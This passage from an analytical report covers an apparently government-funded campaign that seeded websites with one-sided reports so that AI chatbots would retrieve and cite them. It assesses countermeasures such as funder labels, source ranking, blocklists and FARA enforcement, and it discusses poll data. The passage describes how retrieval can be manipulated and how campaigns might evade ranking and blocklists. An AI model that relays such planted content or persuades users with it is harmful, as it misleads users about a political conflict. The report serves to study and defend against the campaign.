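| Chicago Council | Average warmth towards Israel | 58 (2022) | 44 |
| Chicago Council | Wants US military aid reduced or stopped | 38% (2012) | 56% |
| Economist/YouGov | Calls Israel an ally | 33% (2022) | 30% |
| Economist/YouGov | Calls Israel friendly | 28% (2022) | 20% |
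| Economist/YouGov | Calls Israel an enemy | 4% (2022) | 14% |

The fall in the share calling Israel an ally is small enough to be due to chance, but the rise in the share calling it an enemy is not. On 4 December, Ynet reported that, for the first time in the Reagan Institute's survey, more respondents opposed supplying weapons to Israel than supported it.

These figures depend heavily on question wording. Ynet's headline on the Reagan survey states that half of young Americans see Israel as an enemy, while the Economist/YouGov poll found only 16% among people aged 18 to 29. About 80% of people aged 65 and over called Israel an ally in the Reagan survey, compared with 34% in the Economist/YouGov poll. The Economist/YouGov poll also offered "friendly" and "unfriendly" as answers, which probably explains most of the gap.

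Margaret DeReus, the pro-Palestinian campaigner, told 404 Media that Israel's effort "isn't working" and couldn't reverse the growth in support for Palestinians. She may be right, but falling support for Israel doesn't prove it. A campaign's effect is the difference between current opinion and what opinion would have been without the campaign. If the wars in Gaza and Iran lowered support for Israel by six points and Israeli publicity raised it by one, polls would show a five-point fall even though the publicity had worked.

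Reports about the campaign could also have made people like Israel less, and this backlash would be part of the campaign's effect. Falling support is one reason Israel has been spending so much on publicity, so spending and unpopularity would rise together even if the publicity helped a little.

Polls are too imprecise to settle the question. With the margin of error the Economist and YouGov reported, two polls would reliably detect only a change of about six points or more. To detect the 0.02-point change in the example above, a pollster would have to interview nearly 100 million people for each poll.

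Supporters of Israel also assume, without enough evidence, that their opponents' propaganda has changed public opinion. The US ambassador to Israel, Mike Huckabee, blamed "propaganda" for Americans' worsening views of Israel and singled out a television advertisement against military aid. The Jerusalem Post pointed out that the poll showing those views came out the day before the advertisement aired and didn't ask people what had shaped their opinions.

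### Showing the funder beside the link

The Al Jazeera opinion article *Israel takes its war on Palestine into the AI age* calls on AI developers to build stronger safeguards against fabricated institutions, search engines to get better at recognising genuine expertise, and governments to enforce disclosure laws. The least restrictive way to act on this is to put the funder's name next to the link. A reader would then see "Hanover Institute for Public Policy, funded by the Israeli government" without opening the page.

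A chatbot company could check each cited address against a list of websites and their funders. The FARA register could supply some of the names, but it is mostly copies of documents, so somebody would have to extract the website addresses and keep the list up to date. Most of this work would fall on AI companies, since registered agents already disclose their clients.

The evidence on warnings is mixed. In *Just the Facts*, warning people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect, and belief still fell by 9.1 points. The estimated difference from the ordinary conversation ranged from a loss of 6.1 points to a gain of 2.5, so the warning may have had some effect.

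*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that a chatbot persuades people less when they think it is politically biased. The researchers told some participants that ChatGPT's training data leaned left or right, and told others about political donations by OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman. A funding label resembles these warnings more than a general notice about persuasion, because readers can see from it which way the source may lean.

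Labels would cover only the funders the list's compilers know about. If a government hired an unregistered contractor, its site would carry no label and might look more independent than Hanover's labelled one, so the system could penalise publishers that follow the law. A label beside the link also wouldn't help if the chatbot repeats a claim without linking to its source, or finds it on another website that copied Hanover.

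The compilers would also have to decide what counts as government funding. Public broadcasters, universities and aid organisations all take public money, but governments control what they publish to very different degrees. Using the same label for all of them would be accurate but not very informative.

Another approach is to teach users about AI persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) supports doing this briefly. Such teaching doesn't require anyone to identify a site's funder, but someone has to deliver it to users, and general suspicion could make them doubt good answers too.

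### Ranking by institutional record

A search engine or chatbot could give more weight to publishers with a history that outsiders can check. It might look for a legal registration, a street address, named authors, older publications and references from established organisations. Hanover would do badly on nearly all of these, and the check would work even if nobody knew who funded Hanover.

Much of the harm from stricter source ranking would fall on new organisations, local groups with little money and writers who need anonymity. A Palestinian collecting testimony in Gaza might not belong to a registered institute and might have good reasons not to publish their name. A ranking system that demoted Hanover for having no bylines could demote this person's work too.

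A well-funded campaign could meet most of the requirements. An agency can register a company, rent an office and pay a few people to put their names on reports. Older publications are harder to fake, but the agency could buy or fund an institute that already has them. Government ministries would score well too, so the ranking could replace Hanover with the Israeli ministry whose figures Hanover was repeating.

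A publisher with a good record can still be wrong, so the search system would also need to compare its reports with other evidence, particularly on subjects where established institutions disagree.

### Excluding known influence sites

An AI company can add a website to a blocklist so that its chatbot stops retrieving pages from it. The block applies from the next search and requires little work, but users can no longer reach the site through the chatbot, including those who want to know how Israel answers an accusation.

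A blocked site is easy to replace. Blocking Hanover after Politico's report would not have stopped the wider effort, because IsraelFact had been publishing for about a month when Thakker reported on it on 22 September. Thakker tied IsraelFact to a $1 million effort, the same amount as Piro's two orders combined. The effort and the orders may belong to one account, though the match could be a coincidence.

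The harder problem is who decides what goes on the list. Many people would support removing a fake institute, but a rule against government-funded publishers would also cover Al Jazeera, which receives money from Qatar. *Should Western Tech Giants Partner with Pro-Hamas Network Al Jazeera?*, a hostile opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, argues that Qatar's media laws make the network's output "anything but independent". A chatbot company that blocked Hanover but kept Al Jazeera would have to defend that choice to Israel's supporters, and one that blocked both would lose a major source of reporting from Gaza.

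A rule against deception would be easier to defend than one based on funding or political position. It could cover invented institutions, hidden ownership and networks of sites falsely presented as unrelated. Hanover would still be a borderline case because of the notice in its footer. Lowering its rank and labelling it, except when users ask for it by name, would be more proportionate than a complete ban.

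Companies could reduce the risk of political favouritism by publishing their criteria and the list, and by letting publishers appeal. Anthropic's statement to the Washington Examiner and OpenAI's to NPR describe general efforts to use reliable sources, but not how either company would treat a particular site. Although publishing the list would help other campaigns avoid detection, keeping it secret would let a few companies heavily influence political information without outside scrutiny.

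Telling the model to be accurate is less controversial, but it probably wouldn't do much to counter Hanover. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested AI persuasion on 3,996 Americans. Models could promote conspiracy theories effectively, but much less so when told to provide only accurate information. But Hanover misleads mainly by omission, so an instruction to include the strongest contrary evidence would address the problem more directly.

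### Enforcing FARA

The Justice Department could require Piro to move its notice to the top of each report, and check whether the agency filed every report on time. This would place little burden on registered agents. A chatbot's software would also be more likely to pick up a notice at the top along with the text, although it could still leave the notice out.

FARA does little to limit the scale of a campaign whose backers have registered. The Washington Examiner judged that Parscale and Israel had been more open than many foreign agents. Craig Holman of the advocacy group Public Citizen nevertheless told the newspaper that Israel's efforts were "anything but normal lobbying activity". He objected partly to the number of methods Israel uses, which a disclosure law doesn't limit. FARA also doesn't require a chatbot company to pass on a publisher's notice.

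Stricter enforcement could also become selective. In July, Republican lawmakers urged Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, to investigate alleged foreign influence on campaigns against data centres (Mizell, 2026, *Blanche urged to investigate alleged foreign influence in fight against data centers*). They were mainly concerned about groups with links to China.

*AI Critics Foreign Agents Under New DOJ Warning* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September the Justice Department threatened critics of AI and data centres with "criminal liability" if it deemed that their activities furthered foreign propaganda. Mills writes for Auton AI News, a small outlet, so the account needs some caution. Mills also reported that Senator Tom Cotton and House Republicans had opened investigations into alleged Chinese influence on opposition to AI infrastructure. If officials use FARA mainly against their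 political opponents, stronger enforcement could frighten genuine domestic critics while leaving friendly governments' campaigns alone.

The Justice Department would probably not have supported a new law on chatbots and foreign propaganda that autumn. On 27 September, *AG Blanche rejects calls for new AI laws* (Bacall, 2026) reported that Blanche thought existing laws were enough. He was responding to AI agents that had targeted government websites, a different problem from Hanover, but he objected to new AI regulation generally.

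### Public records of campaigns

A public record could connect the website, the contractor and the government behind a campaign, and keep copies of pages that might later change. The FARA register already does part of this. Its copy of the Hanover Institute for Public Policy report on war crimes, for example, is stamped with the minute the department received it. A better record would let anyone search by web address, so that a journalist or a chatbot company could find the funder without knowing Piro's name.

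A record of these campaigns needs paid editors to check entries, correct mistakes and deal with complaints from the people named. If it relies on news reports, it will miss campaigns that no journalist has noticed, and it may list others only after chatbots have started citing their pages.

The AI Incident Database's entry on the affair, *Incident 1659*, shows how difficult classification is. It lists OpenAI and Perplexity as alleged developers, and Piro, Havas Media Germany, LaPam and the Israeli government among the alleged deployers. It names chatbot users and the American public among those allegedly harmed. The entry relies on two news reports, from Politico and the Guardian, and its editors cite the Pravda network as a similar case.

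Piro published pages that chatbots found, but it did not run the chatbots, so "deployer" is an awkward term for it. The database's categories better suit a company whose own AI system causes harm than a publisher trying to influence someone else's system. The harm is also only alleged.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that classifies Clock Tower X's programme as an "AI Incident", citing harm to the public interest and to reputation. The entry, *Israel Funds AI Chatbot Manipulation Campaign to Influence Gaza War Narratives*, links the case to the OECD's principles on democracy and human autonomy, and on transparency. The page labels its description and reasoning as AI-generated and states that its information does not represent the OECD's official views.

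The OECD uses "incident" for events that have led to harm and "hazard" for events that could plausibly do so. The entry uses "incident" on the grounds that the campaign manipulated training data and directly affected chatbots' answers. The citations support part of this, but the evidence on training data is weak and nobody has measured harm to the public, so "hazard" would fit the published evidence better. A chatbot that retrieved the entry while answering a question about Israeli propaganda could repeat the overstatement as an OECD finding.
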